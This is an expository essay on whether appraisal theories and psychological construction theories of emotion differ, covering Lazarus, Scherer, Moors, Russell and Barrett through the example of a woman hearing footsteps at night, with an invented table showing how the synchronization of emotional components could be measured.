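# Whether appraisal theories and psychological construction theories of emotion really differ

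## What appraisal theories and construction theories say

Appraisal theories explain an emotion by how a person evaluates what is happening to her, given what she cares about, while psychological construction theories explain it by ingredients found in every mental state, such as bodily feeling and the concepts people use to make sense of that feeling. Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus founded appraisal theory in the 1960s. Construction theory has roots in Wilhelm Wundt and William James, and its best-known living proponents are James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett. Psychologists disagree about how much the two kinds of theory now differ. Some have tried to merge them, while Barrett holds that people who read construction theory with the usual assumptions about emotion will misunderstand it.

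One example can carry all the theories. A woman is walking home at night and hears footsteps behind her. (Russell's own example is Alice, who meets a bear in the woods. It moves to the street without much trouble.)

She then has an emotional episode, a stretch of time in which evaluation, motivation, body, behavior and feeling change in a way people would call emotional. *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories* (Moors, 2017) lists five components that theorists commonly find in such an episode. The cognitive component is a change in how she processes information, so that she takes the footsteps for a threat. The motivational component is a change in her action tendencies, meaning her readiness to act in a certain way, whether or not she does. In this case, she wants to run. The somatic component is what happens inside her body, such as a rush of adrenaline. The motor component is what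 an onlooker could see, her startled face and quicker pace. The experiential component is what the episode feels like to her.

Theorists have never agreed on which of these components *is* the emotion. James picked the experience, the behaviorist John Watson picked the bodily response, and others have picked nearly every combination. Most of the theorists below avoid the choice by talking about episodes and their components.

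### The appraisal theorist's account

Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues (2013), in *Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, define appraisal as a process that detects and assesses what the environment means for a person's well-being. Well-being covers her needs, attachments, values, current goals and beliefs, in short anything she cares about. Appraisal theorists then go further than the general claim that thinking affects feeling, because they name the criteria on which the evaluation runs. For the woman in the street the usual ones come out roughly like this:

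- Goal relevance: do the footsteps bear on anything she cares about? Yes, on her safety.
- Goal congruence: do they help or hinder? They hinder.
- Expectedness: did she see this coming? No, the street was empty a minute ago.
- Agency: who brought it about? Someone else.
- Control: can she do anything about it? Not much.

The set of values is her appraisal profile. Most theorists would add certainty (whether she knows what will happen next), and some add urgency, fairness or compatibility with social norms. None of them claims the list is complete.

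She does not have to work through these criteria deliberately. If the situation is new to her, her mind may compute the values on the spot from the hour, the empty street and the sound. If someone once robbed her on this road, the footsteps may reactivate a set of values stored from that experience. Both processes can be fast and unconscious. She also keeps evaluating the situation as it unfolds. A pounding heart may lower her estimate of how well she could cope. Crossing the road changes the situation, and if the footsteps do not follow, she evaluates it again.

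Appraisal theory was designed to explain why one event produces different emotions in different people. A second woman who hears the same footsteps but recognizes her brother's walk will appraise them differently and feel relief. In Moors and colleagues' version, the link between events and emotions varies from person to person, while the link between appraisals and emotions stays stable.

Theorists outside the family also mention appraisal, so using the word doesn't make a theory an appraisal theory. In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors reduces the family's commitments to two. The first is that there are regularities to discover between situations and the components of emotional episodes. The second is that a mental process of appraisal produces those regularities. Suppose a man really is following the woman, but she is wearing headphones and hasn't detected him. The second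 commitment implies that nothing happens in her, even though the situation is dangerous and she has little control over it. Most appraisal theorists do allow that the components may change without appraisal, through direct stimulation of the brain or imitation of someone else.

Appraisal theorists disagree about how a profile of appraisal values produces an emotion. In a discrete appraisal theory, such as Lazarus's or Ira Roseman's, certain profiles each trigger one emotion. For example, "relevant, hindering, hard to control" adds up to *danger*, which triggers fear, and fear brings with it the tendency to flee, the adrenaline, the fearful face, the flight and the feeling. In a dimensional appraisal theory, such as Klaus Scherer's, each value separately shapes part of what follows, without the values being combined into a single verdict. Goal relevance determines how strong the action tendency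 is, and goal congruence determines whether it points toward the thing or away from it. With little control, the person adjusts to the situation, while with more control she tries to make the situation adjust to her.

The two versions give different accounts of what happens if the woman turns round and sees a boy of twelve following her as a prank. She now has more control. For the discrete theorist, she has switched from fear to anger, and a new package has replaced the old one. For the dimensional theorist, one value has changed and so has one aspect of her readiness to act. She now wants to tell him off instead of getting away. On this view, people may call that anger, but the word explains nothing. The two versions also differ in how many emotions they allow. Two criteria with two values each can distinguish four emotions, whereas seven criteria with continuous values can distinguish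 infinitely many. Moors cautions that both versions are idealized and that probably no author holds either in full, but much of the later argument about convergence depends on which one is meant.

### Russell's account

In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) holds that the woman already has core affect before she hears the footsteps. Core affect is the feeling, present to some degree at any time, of being well or unwell and activated or calm. He compares it to felt body temperature. She can notice it whenever she likes, it does not depend on having words such as "hot" and "cold", and it is not *about* anything. At each moment it is a single point on two axes, pleasure and activation. On her way home, tired and fairly content, she is somewhere on the pleasant, low-activation side.

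The footsteps push her core affect toward displeasure and high activation. She then attributes the change to them, and they become the object of her state. This attribution is usually quick and often right, but it is an inference, since people have no direct access to the causes of their core affect. A stressful week at work or a late coffee may also have contributed, but she will attribute the whole change to the footsteps.

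Next she assesses what the footsteps mean for her goals and what is likely to happen. Russell calls this step appraisal, as appraisal theorists do, but for him it is one component among several and does not direct the others. She crosses the road because crossing is a sensible solution to the problem. Her heart speeds up partly because of her core affect and partly because her body is preparing to move fast. Each component has its own explanation, and none of these explanations includes an event called fear, so Russell's theory rules out "She crossed because she was afraid" as an explanation.

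Fear enters Russell's account through categorization, which means treating a state or situation as an instance of a concept. Russell thinks of the concept of fear as a script, a mental sketch of the typical cause, feelings and actions and the order in which they come. At some point the woman may notice that what is happening to her resembles the script, and then she experiences herself as afraid. This emotional meta-experience is an additional event, and she might reach her front door without having it. A passer-by could also apply the concept to her, and the two of them could disagree about whether she is afraid.

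Russell compares emotions to constellations. The stars in the Big Dipper are there, and so is their arrangement as seen from Earth, but no force holds them together as a dipper. He supports this with the variety of what people call fear. In his examples, Alice runs from a bear, squashes a spider that she fears although she knows it is harmless, and speeds toward the airport when she is afraid of missing a flight. These cases would be hard to explain if fear were one mechanism with one output. A discrete appraisal theorist can reply that fear fixes only an abstract aim, such as getting out of danger, and leaves the means open, though this explains the airport case better than the spider case.

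### Barrett's account

Barrett's account shares much with Russell's. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau also treat affect as a basic property of the mind that psychology cannot reduce to anything simpler. But Barrett disagrees with Russell about when the emotion concept has its effect.

In Russell's version, the woman's state comes first and she may then categorize it. In Barrett's version, set out in *Ten Common Misconceptions About Psychological Construction Theories of Emotion* (2015), knowledge from past experience comes first. The brain continually uses it to generate predictions, including predictions about the inside of the body, and tests them against sensory input. As the woman enters the dark street, her brain is already using earlier dark streets to predict the next signals from her heart and lungs. She then hears footsteps. Where prediction and input differ, her brain can revise the prediction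 or change the input, for instance by making her turn her head. Through repeated rounds of this, past instances of fear give her quickened heartbeat its meaning and its use in the situation, and this is the instance of fear, with no separate step of labeling a finished state. As anatomical support, Barrett points out that for every connection carrying sensory signals from the thalamus to the cortex, ten run the other way. This shows that the brain has ample wiring for prediction, but not that the predictions contain emotion concepts.

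Barrett called this the conceptual act theory at the time, and its present name comes from *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016). In this theory, an emotion concept is a collection of varied past instances with no common core, because Barrett rejects essentialism, the assumption that all instances of a category share a hidden cause or a typical pattern. So a woman with a different history could construct a different emotion, perhaps excitement, from much the same heartbeat and the same footsteps. An appraisal theorist would agree about the outcome and say that her history had changed her appraisals.

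Barrett grants that appraisal theorists also let knowledge influence emotion, but usually as a reaction to incoming stimulation, whereas in her own theory knowledge drives the process from the start. According to Moors, the difference is that appraisal theorists think the woman can have a full emotional experience without categorizing it as fear or as anything else, while Barrett thinks she cannot. Russell is closer to the appraisal theorists here than to Barrett. He thinks the woman needs a concept to have the experience of *being afraid*, and that anyone needs one to count the episode as fear, but that her displeasure, her racing heart and her dash across the road can all occur without one.

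### The continuum of Gross and Barrett

Gross and Barrett (2011), in *Emotion Generation and Emotion Regulation*, place all these positions on a single line with four zones. They wanted to explain why researchers disagree about whether regulating an emotion differs from having one. Basic emotion theories, at the left end, hold that fear, anger and a few other emotions each have a dedicated biological mechanism. Appraisal theories come next, followed by psychological construction theories. Social construction theories, at the right end, treat emotions as cultural performances, in which being angry means knowing and enacting the local script for anger.

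They compare the zones on ten questions. These are their answers for the two middle zones, slightly reworded:

| Question | Appraisal | Psychological construction |
|---|---|---|
| Are emotions unique mental states? | Yes | No |
| Do special mechanisms cause them? | Varies by model | No |
| Does each emotion have its own brain circuit? | No | No |
| Does each show uniquely in face, voice and body? | Varies by model | No |
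| Does each have its own response tendency? | In most models | No |
| Is experience a necessary feature? | Yes | Yes |
| What is universal? | Appraisals | Psychological ingredients |
| How important is variability? | Varies by model | Emphasized |
| What do humans share with other animals? | Some appraisals | Affect |
| What did evolution shape? | Cognitive appraisals | Basic ingredients |

The table gives directly opposite answers only on whether emotions are unique mental states, with a yes for appraisal theories and a no for construction theories. On special mechanisms, outward signs and variability, its answer for appraisal theories is "varies by model", so whether they disagree with construction theories depends on the appraisal theorist. The answers about universals, animals and evolution do differ, but they would conflict only if appraisal could not be one of the basic ingredients,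 and Moors thinks it can be. She writes that in the dimensional version of appraisal theory, as in construction theories, emotional episodes emerge from processes that are not specific to emotion. Dimensional theorists also separate emotional from unemotional episodes only by degree, chiefly by how much is at stake for the person, so even the yes on unique mental states looks doubtful for them, and the table describes Lazarus's theory better than Scherer's.

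Gross and Barrett call the border between appraisal and construction theories continuous because the theories within each zone change from left to right. In the models at the left of the appraisal zone, which date from the 1960s and 1970s, appraisals work like switches, and a certain pattern of them triggers an emotion. Toward the middle, appraisals become parts of the emotion. At the right edge, they describe what it is like to have the emotion, so that to be angry is to experience offense and to be sad is to experience loss, and the theorist takes no position on mechanism. Just across the border are the construction theories that Gross and Barrett call emergent, in which emotions are more than the sum of their ingredients. Wundt compared this to water, which has properties that neither hydrogen nor oxygen has alone. Near the border, the appraisal view of an emotion as an emergent act of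 making meaning is hard to distinguish from the construction view of it as an emergent product of ingredients that include making meaning. Further right are the elemental construction theories, such as Russell's, in which an emotion is nothing more than its ingredients.

Gross and Barrett's placement of the theories on a single line is a good argument for continuity at the border between the two families, but a weak one for the claim that the families are close overall. They admit that each of their questions could be a separate dimension and that they use one line for convenience. On that line, Russell is further from the appraisal theorists than the emergent constructionists are, and Barrett seems to belong with the emergent group because she describes emotions as wholes with new functions. But on whether a person needs a concept to have an emotional experience, Russell is closer to the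 appraisal theorists than Barrett is. A general verdict of "converged" or "not converged" will hide the fact that two theories can be close on one question and far apart on another.

### What the theorists would have to settle

The disagreement is easier to handle as separate questions about the woman in the street.

One disagreement is about whether appraisals cause the other components of an emotion. Suppose a woman hears footsteps, her heart races, and she judges that she has little control. Most appraisal theorists think the judgment helped cause the racing heart. Russell accepts that such influences exist but thinks they are weak, because the footsteps also affect each component in other ways. Appraisal theorists reply that most of those effects also depend on appraisal. Gerald Clore and Andrew Ortony, whom Gross and Barrett place in the appraisal zone, have given up the causal claim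 and use appraisals to describe the situation and the feeling.

Another question is whether emotion is a scientific kind, a set whose members have enough in common for one explanation to cover them. If it is, her fright and her grief at a funeral belong to the same kind, and a hard sprint does not. Dimensional appraisal theorists say it is, though as a matter of degree. Russell says that people group these episodes for their own purposes and that science should explain their components instead.

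The question of whether emotions require concepts matters most for creatures that may lack concepts, such as babies. Moors and colleagues report that a baby's general distress separates into sadness and anger once the baby can perceive who or what caused the trouble, which they take as evidence of a new appraisal. A theorist on Barrett's side would ask what the baby had learned about anger by then, and it may be hard to distinguish the effects of learning about anger from those of learning to perceive causes.

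Finding no brain circuit unique to fear would count against basic emotion theory, but it would not separate dimensional appraisal theories from Russell's, because Russell predicts that result and dimensional appraisal theorists don't need such a circuit either. Appraisal theory is also hard to refute. Moors concedes that nobody can realistically show that there are *no* regularities between situations and emotional components, and since most appraisal theorists do not regard appraisal as a necessary cause, a reaction without appraisal would not refute their theory. She recommends testing particular links, such as whether an obstacle to a person's goals activates the muscle that draws the brows together. Dimensional appraisal theorists and Russell disagree about how strong such links are. If the woman were recorded on a hundred walks home, the appraisal theorist would expect her sense of control,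 her urge to run and her pulse to change closely together, while Russell would expect them often to change separately. Testing Barrett's theory requires a different experiment, one that changes the concepts available to the woman but keeps the footsteps the same.

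## Whether appraisals cause, make up or describe emotion

The woman in the street judges that she has little control over what happens next, her heart races, and she wants to run. Psychologists who accept all of this can still disagree about how the judgment relates to her fear. They have made three claims about that relation.

The causal claim is that the judgment is an event that comes before the emotion and brings it about. If she had judged differently, she would have had a different emotion or none. The constitutive claim is that the judgment is one part of the emotion, which need not come before the other parts or produce them. The descriptive claim is that "I have little control here" correctly describes what her experience is like and what it is about. A theorist who claims only this takes no position on how she came to have the experience.

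Lazarus and Roseman claim that appraisals cause emotion. The social psychologist Brian Parkinson, a critic of appraisal theory, describes Lazarus's version in *Journeys to the Center of Emotion* (2013). For Lazarus, the immediate cause of any emotion is the person's grasp of a core relational theme, which is what the situation as a whole means for her, such as danger or loss.

Scherer and Nico Frijda, another appraisal theorist, make the constitutive claim by counting appraisal among the components of an emotional episode, but they also keep the causal claim. Many researchers make both claims without remarking on it. Sander and colleagues (2018) call the appraisal component "constitutive for the unfolding" of changes in an emotion, a phrase that could express either claim. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits* (2025) describes appraisal as both the cognitive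 component of an emotional episode and what starts it.

Clore and Ortony claim that appraisals describe emotion. *The Experience of Emotion* (Barrett, Mesquita and colleagues, 2007) similarly places the content of an emotional experience at the level of psychological description and its causes at the level of neurobiology. On that division, "I have little control here" is part of the content, and finding out what in the brain produced it is a separate task.

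### If appraisal is part of an emotion, can it cause the emotion?

Moors took up the trouble with holding both the causal and the constitutive claim in a 2013 paper on the causal role of appraisal. The problem consists of four statements that look reasonable one at a time:

1. An appraisal is a part of the emotion.
2. The appraisal causes the emotion.
3. "The emotion" means the same thing in both of these claims, namely the whole episode.
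4. Nothing can cause a whole that it is a part of, because it would then have to cause itself.

They cannot all be true. Someone who accepts the principle about wholes and parts has to give up one of the others.

One solution is to say that appraisal is not part of the emotion, so it can cause the emotion. Moors reports that Carroll Izard and Peter Lang counted every component except the cognitive one as part of the emotion, and that Frijda in 1986 counted only the action tendency and the experience. But this is a decision about how to use the word "emotion", and the woman's judgment has the same relation to her racing heart under either definition. Clore and Ortony avoid the problem by dropping the causal claim.

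Moors denies that the two claims have to be about the same thing. In the passage that Parkinson quotes from her paper, the appraisal process produces an output that is one component of the emotion and causes the others: the action tendency, the bodily response, the expression and the feeling. Similarly, the first collision in a motorway pile-up is part of the pile-up and causes the later collisions. People can say without paradox that it caused the pile-up, because they mean that it caused the rest.

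Her version even allows the stronger claim that the appraisal process causes the whole emotional episode. If only the output of that process is a component of the episode, the process itself is not, so it could cause the whole episode without causing itself. It would produce the output directly and the other components through the output.

This solution is logically sound, but it works better for the woman's heart than for her feelings. In Moors's account, the content of a feeling consists of whatever aspects of the other components reach consciousness, and appraisal is one of those components. So when the woman feels that the situation is out of her hands, her appraisal is part of the feeling, and saying that it causes the feeling raises the original problem again within a single component. Moors could answer that the appraisal exists first as an unconscious representation and becomes conscious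 later. That would preserve the causal claim, but it would require evidence for an appraisal that nobody can report.

The other components also affect appraisal, as when the woman's pounding heart lowers her estimate of how well she could cope. Frijda, himself an appraisal theorist, and Marcel Zeelenberg argued in *Appraisal* (2001) that appraisals appear as consequences of emotions as well as antecedents, and that much of the research meant to support appraisal theory fails to separate the two. The claim that appraisal causes the other components is still coherent, because her estimate when she hears the footsteps and her estimate two seconds later are different events. The earlier estimate can speed up her heart, and her pounding heart can then change the later one. But the claim will be true at some moments of an episode and false at others.

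Lazarus and Roseman cannot use the escape so easily. In a discrete appraisal theory, appraisal comes first, then fear, then the adrenaline and the flight. If fear is a collection of components that includes the appraisal and the flight, it cannot also come between them. Moors suggests two repairs. Fear might be just one of the components, such as a general tendency to get out of danger, which would then lead to the adrenaline and the running. This makes the theory hard to tell from some dimensional ones, in which a general action tendency gives rise to more specific ones. Alternatively, the *detection* of fear might come in between. The woman's mind would register that this is a case of fear, and her body would then prepare to flee. Dimensional theorists reject any such step. It is also odd for Lazarus, because it puts the recognition of an emotion before most of the emotion and gives emotion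 concepts the early role one expects from Barrett.

### Whether a component has to be specific to emotion

Another objection applies only to the constitutive claim. People evaluate things against their goals all day, mostly without emotion. The woman looked at a bus timetable that morning, saw that a change to the route did not affect her, and thought no more about it. Moors concedes that appraisal is not specific to emotion. Appraising something as irrelevant to one's goals produces no emotional components, so appraisal is not sufficient for emotion, and most appraisal theorists do not regard it as necessary either. An objector can argue that a component of emotion must be specific to emotion, so appraisal can't be one and is at most a general mental process that sometimes precedes an emotion.

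The weak premise is that a component of emotion must be specific to emotion. A racing heart also occurs during a sprint, and people can want to leave a dull party without being afraid of it. If the premise were true, emotions would have hardly any components.

In *Emotions Represent Evaluative Properties Unconsciously*, the philosopher Bonard (2024) defines emotion without relying on the premise. He describes emotions as episodes that *paradigmatically* comprise appraisal and the other four components, but he treats none of the five as essential. Since artificial stimulation can bypass appraisal, he limits his claims about appraisal to emotions that arise in the normal way. On a definition like this, appraisal can be a standard component of emotion without being necessary or sufficient for it.

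This is a good reply, but appraisal theorists who defend appraisal as a component in this way accept what construction theorists have always said, that emotions consist of ingredients found in other mental states. They also need another way to distinguish a fright from a sprint, because both involve a fast heartbeat, an urge to move and some evaluation of how things are going.

Moors would point again to how much is at stake for the person. Barrett (2017), in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion*, replies that nervous systems make every action goal relevant, since actions that served no goal would waste energy. But goal relevance comes in degrees, so this objection is less serious than it would be if relevance were all or nothing. The woman has more at stake when she hears the footsteps than when she scratches her nose.

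### An experience of novelty without a novelty detector

The woman experiences the footsteps as unexpected. Barrett argues that it does not follow that a process in her mind checks events for novelty. The novelty is part of the *content* of her experience, and the *process* that produced this content may not be one that detects novelty. Similarly, a driver can be right that her car pulls to the left even though the cause is a soft tire and not a device for pulling left.

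Barrett uses this distinction to divide the appraisal theorists. She says Arnold, Lazarus, Frijda, Roseman and Scherer treat appraisals as literal mechanisms, so that a novelty detector produces the experience of novelty and another mechanism evaluates goal relevance. In her reading, Clore and Ortony use the same words only for features of experience, which makes their theory easier to combine with construction theories. She also charges appraisal theorists with essentialism, partly on the grounds that they assume each feature has a mechanism of the same name.

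At least one appraisal theorist, Moors, does not need such detectors. In her theory, any operation that produces a representation of appraisal values will do. For instance, if the footsteps trigger the memory of a whole appraisal profile, the woman does not need to check each criterion separately.

Moors gives her reasons in *Appraisal is Transactional, Not All-inclusive, and Cognitive in a Broad Sense*, her reply to Parkinson and other commentators. She defines appraisal by its function, which is to take in a stimulus together with the person's goals, expectations and ability to cope, and to produce appraisal values. She does not specify which operations come in between, partly because psychologists find it notoriously hard to tell which kind is at work in a given case. She uses "representation" to mean only what one has to assume to explain why the same input does not always produce the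 same output. Unlike a knee jerk, a reaction to footsteps requires such an assumption, because it depends on whose footsteps the hearer thinks they are.

Barrett's argument therefore counts against a theory with one dedicated check for each criterion, but not against Moors's version. Moors's definition is broad enough that the predicting brain in Barrett's theory might satisfy it, if the brain's predictions and prediction errors together form representations such as "unexpected" and "bad for me". Barrett would presumably not want to call that appraisal.

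Parkinson objects to this permissiveness, calling appraisal an "elastic construct". He suspects that its defenders have specified where the process starts and ends without explaining what happens in between. He gives the example of a person who decides, after careful reflection, that an emotional reaction is warranted, and then works one up. The reflection uses the right information and reaches the right kind of conclusion, so it seems to count as appraisal, although it is nothing like what appraisal theorists usually have in mind. Moors replies that her definition is broad about mechanisms but much narrower about function, because not all kinds of information lead to emotions.

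Her answer is fair, though limited, since the causal claim still has content without the detectors. It implies that features of a situation affect the woman's readiness to act only if she registers them, consciously or not, and that they do so through a fairly short list of criteria. One of Moors's examples shows how researchers could test the second implication. One group of researchers found that a person's social status influences whether he behaves aggressively. Moors would not add status to the list if it worked through control, for instance because people of high status think they can handle the consequences. An experimenter could compare people who differ in status but see themselves as having equal control. If status still affected aggression, the list would need a new entry. If many factors had effects although nobody had evaluated them, that would count against the causal claim,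 whatever the mechanism.

Construction theorists accept that mental states can be causes. Parkinson and Barrett both allow that thinking they are angry may make people more aggressive. In Cunningham, Dunham and Stillman's construction model, core affect can even arise from an appraisal that the situation differs from what the person wanted or expected. The claim that appraisals cause emotion therefore doesn't cleanly separate the two families of theories.

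### Describing without explaining

Moors finds it puzzling that Clore and Ortony use the same appraisal terms for the situation and for the feeling. How could a feature of the situation become part of the feeling without some mental process? If a man is following a woman who can't hear him because she is wearing headphones, "dangerous" and "hard to control" describe her situation but not her feeling. Once she takes the headphones off and hears him, they describe both. Applying the terms to her situation and her feeling does not explain what changed in her.

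This is a good objection to anyone who denies that there is such a process. A descriptive theorist need not deny it, however. She can accept that something connects the street to the feeling and decline to say that it evaluates the street for control, expectedness and the rest. She has then left a question open, which is a limitation of her theory and not a mistake in it. (The later work of Ortony and Clore fills in much more detail about the descriptions themselves.)

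Bonard overlooks this option when he argues that the major construction theorists, too, are committed to an appraisal process. He reasons that they distinguish emotions by the psychological situations in which they arise, and he cites Ortony and Clore. But a person can accept the regularity that fear arises in dangerous situations without believing in a process that evaluates danger.

He has better evidence that some evaluation happens outside awareness. Öhman and Soares showed people pictures of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms for 20 or 30 milliseconds, too briefly to see consciously. When people had to guess what they had seen, they did no better than chance. But those who had been shown snakes or spiders reported feeling more negative, more aroused and less dominant than the others. A description of what people experience will not explain a result like this, because they never experienced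 the relevant difference between the pictures.

The result still doesn't show that people *appraised* the snakes. A fixed link between the shape of a snake and a bad feeling could have produced it, and Moors's definition excludes fixed links. The evidence would be stronger if hidden pictures affected the same people differently after their goals changed.

### What evidence would favor each claim

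To support the causal claim, an experimenter has to change an appraisal before the other components change and keep everything else the same. For example, she could play the same unpleasant noise to all participants, tell half of them that pressing a button will stop it, and record everyone's heart rate and the activity of the muscle that draws the brows together. If those who believed they could stop the noise reacted differently, even though none of them had pressed the button, their appraisal of control would be a good candidate for the cause.

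According to Moors, researchers have manipulated appraisals with real events, films and written scenarios, and with more direct methods such as priming people with appraisal words. Parkinson does not dispute that such manipulations affect bodily and neural responses, facial activity and reported feelings. But he doubts that they show as much as appraisal theorists would like, because other things have comparable effects. Exertion speeds up the body, sudden changes in stimulation set off reflexes, and people's faces mimic the faces around them. The experiments therefore show that appraisal can contribute to an emotion, but not how often it coordinates one.

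An appraisal theorist can deny that the effects of these other causes are emotional, but that is circular if her only reason is that no appraisal took place. She can say that the other causes are really appraisals, but then she has to explain what would not count as one. Or she can accept that emotions have several kinds of cause. The last response is the most plausible, and Moors and most of her colleagues give it, but it means giving up the idea that an appraisal is what makes every emotion an emotion.

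Timing is a separate difficulty. Bonard cites an estimate by Grandjean and Scherer that the mind settles all the main appraisal criteria within 250 milliseconds of the stimulus, and the earliest ones within 50. No one can report on events that fast, and questionnaires may also measure what emotion words mean. Recordings of the brain and face are fast enough, and *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* (2018) combines them. But Moors points out that psychologists have to infer an appraisal from observable responses, which they often count as part of the emotion. A researcher who treats a brain signal as the appraisal and a frown as its effect needs an independent reason to regard the signal as an evaluation.

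One clear case of appraisal preceding emotion would not show that it always does. Parkinson thinks appraisal can also develop alongside the emotion, follow it or be absent. For example, a tired man in a crowded kitchen may snap at people before he notices anything that offends him.

Cases in which the appraisal comes after the bodily change favor the descriptive claim. Suppose strong coffee has set the woman's heart racing, and she then experiences the empty street as threatening and beyond her control. The appraisal terms describe her experience correctly, but the appraisal did not start the racing. One such case proves little, because causal theorists accept that the body influences appraisal. The descriptive theorist would have a strong case if this were the usual order and if changing people's appraisals in advance did not affect their hearts, faces or action tendencies. The experiments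 that Parkinson accepts count against the second condition.

The constitutive claim is the hardest to test. Suppose the woman sees that the footsteps are her brother's. Her judgment changes at once, but her heart keeps pounding for another minute. A theorist who regards appraisal only as a cause of fear can say that the cause has gone and the fear is wearing off, while one who regards it as a part of fear can say that her fear is now incomplete, or over. Both would expect the same recordings from her heart, face and brain. They would disagree about more than the word "fear" only if appraisal and the other components changed together much more closely during emotional episodes than at other times.

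## Scherer's model of emotion as synchronized components

Klaus Scherer believes that appraisal and the other components change together more closely during an emotional episode than at other times, and he makes this part of his definition of emotion. In his component process model, the woman's evaluations, body, face and urges normally vary more or less independently. When she hears the footsteps and evaluates them as important, these components become coupled for a while. Scherer calls this coupling synchronization, and the episode lasts until it ends.

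*Enjoying Sad Music* summarizes what each component does in Scherer's model. Appraisal evaluates objects and events, the bodily component regulates the organism, and action tendencies prepare and direct action. The face and voice communicate reactions and intentions, and feeling monitors the person's state and how she interacts with her surroundings.

Scherer also describes emotions as emergent, a term construction theorists often use, and he has argued that the two families of theories are largely compatible. If any appraisal theory is really a construction theory, it is probably his.

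### From the first check to a feeling

Scherer groups the appraisal criteria into four checks, which come in a fixed order. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* lists what belongs to each. For the woman in the street they would go something like this:

1. **Relevance.** Is the sound new? Is it pleasant or unpleasant in itself? Does it bear on her goals?
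2. **Implications.** Who or what caused it, and what will probably happen next? How far does it depart from what she expected? Does it help or hinder her, and how urgent is it?
3. **Coping potential.** Can anyone influence what happens (control)? Does she herself have the means to do so (power)? If not, could she live with the outcome (adjustment)?
4. **Normative significance.** How does the situation fit her picture of herself and the norms she has taken on? Running away from a harmless neighbor might embarrass her.

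The order saves effort, because she doesn't need to work out whether she can cope with a sound that has nothing to do with her.

Moors and colleagues explain that the checks in Scherer's model can run in parallel, and that the "fixed order" applies only to the arrival of their preliminary results. Other appraisal theorists find even this too restrictive.

A check can draw on stored evaluations or new reasoning. Brosch (2013), in *Comment*, adds a simpler level that needs no learning, such as finding food unpleasant because it tastes bitter. Critics who think appraisal is too slow to start an emotion usually have in mind the most complex level, such as disliking a dish after reading a bad review of the restaurant.

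The model differs most from a discrete appraisal theory in that the results of one check affect the rest of the organism before the later checks are complete. When the woman registers the footsteps as new, she turns her attention to them, her heart briefly slows and she begins to sweat slightly, all before she has worked out whether they are bad news. If she then judges them a threat to her safety, her brow may tense and her heart speed up. If she judges her own power to be low, she may shift from being ready to confront the man to being ready to get away from him. Two seconds later, her face shows the accumulated effects of several evaluations.

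The later components then feed back into the evaluation. *Theory convergence in emotion science is timely and realistic* (Scherer, 2022) gives the example of someone who suffers a loss. His first action tendency is probably aggression, and his body prepares for it. On the next cycle he remembers that the loss was due to his own blunder, which changes his evaluation and his action tendency. The cycles continue until he reaches some kind of closure, though Scherer leaves the criteria for closure open.

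Throughout this process, the brain integrates the changes in all the components into a single representation, the feeling, which it keeps updating. The feeling is unconscious at first, but parts of it can become conscious, and it doesn't need a name. People tend to categorize and name a feeling when they want to tell somebody about it. They match the pattern of their appraisals, action tendencies and nonverbal feeling to the typical pattern for a word such as "anger".

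People often need more than one word to describe what they feel. In a study reported in *The Emotion Process* (Scherer and Moors, 2019), Scherer asked more than 3,000 working adults to imagine overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them at a party. About 43 percent said they would feel anger, 38 percent sadness and 24 percent contempt, and many chose several emotions. Scherer would say that the feeling is a particular mixture and that the words only approximate it. But the party was imaginary, and participants chose from a fixed list of words. Scherer and Moors acknowledge that hardly anyone has tried to measure the nonverbal feeling itself, so this part of the model has the least evidence behind it.

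### How to measure synchronization

Suppose a researcher records three signals from the woman every two seconds. Heart rate stands for the somatic component and brow muscle activity for the motor component. For the motivational component, she turns a dial from 0 to 100 to show how much she wants to get away. The readings below are invented. Each column covers five readings, or about ten seconds.

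| | Before the footsteps | After the footsteps | After she recognizes her brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 73, 75, 74, 72, 76 | 88, 94, 100, 112, 106 | 94, 91, 88, 85, 82 |
| Brow muscle (arbitrary units) | 12, 10, 8, 9, 11 | 14, 30, 22, 46, 38 | 13, 10, 14, 12, 11 |
| Urge to get away (0–100) | 12, 6, 14, 8, 10 | 30, 45, 75, 90, 60 | 21, 12, 15, 9, 18 |
| Correlation of heart and brow | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
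| Correlation of heart and urge | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Correlation of brow and urge | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Average correlation** | **0.00** | **0.83** | **0.27** |

A correlation of 1 means two signals rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means there is no such relation, and −1 means one rises as the other falls. The average goes from 0.00 to 0.83 and back down to 0.27, the rise and fall that Scherer's model predicts.

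A researcher could also use principal component analysis, which calculates how much of the variation in all the signals one shared pattern can explain. With three signals, the share is at least a third even if the signals are unrelated. For the invented readings, it is 42 percent before the footsteps, 89 percent after them and 51 percent once she has recognized her brother.

Coupling also differs from intensity. In the last column, her heart still averages 88 beats per minute, against 74 before the footsteps, but its rate no longer changes in step with her brow and her urge to get away. By the measure of coupling, her fear is nearly over. But Scherer also writes that an emotion episode is marked by how far its components rise above their usual level, and by that measure she is still partly in it. He needs to say which criterion counts when the two conflict, as they probably do at the end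 of most frights.

Real recordings are harder to interpret. Five readings are far too few, because correlations in such a short series can be high by chance. The heart also reacts more slowly than the face, so a researcher who compares the two second by second can miss a real connection, while one who tries every possible delay will find some that aren't real. Sprinting also synchronizes the heart, breathing and legs, even in someone who isn't afraid. Scherer's definition requires changes in all or most of the components, in response to an event that the person has evaluated as important, so a convincing test has to measure appraisal or feeling as well as several bodily signals. Few researchers have done this, and according to Scherer and Moors, most studies relate only two components at a time.

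### Do the checks come in the predicted order?

To test the order of the checks, an experimenter has to give people several kinds of information at once. If she first showed them that an event was new and only later that it was bad for them, the order of their reactions would reflect the order in which she presented the information.

Two experiments met this condition. Both recorded electrical activity from the brain, using 64 scalp electrodes, and from three facial muscle regions (forehead, brow and cheek). In one, 26 people looked at pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures, most of them familiar and some new. In the other, 24 people gambled, and after each bet they learned from the feedback, all at once, how the result affected their goal, how much control there was and how much power they had.

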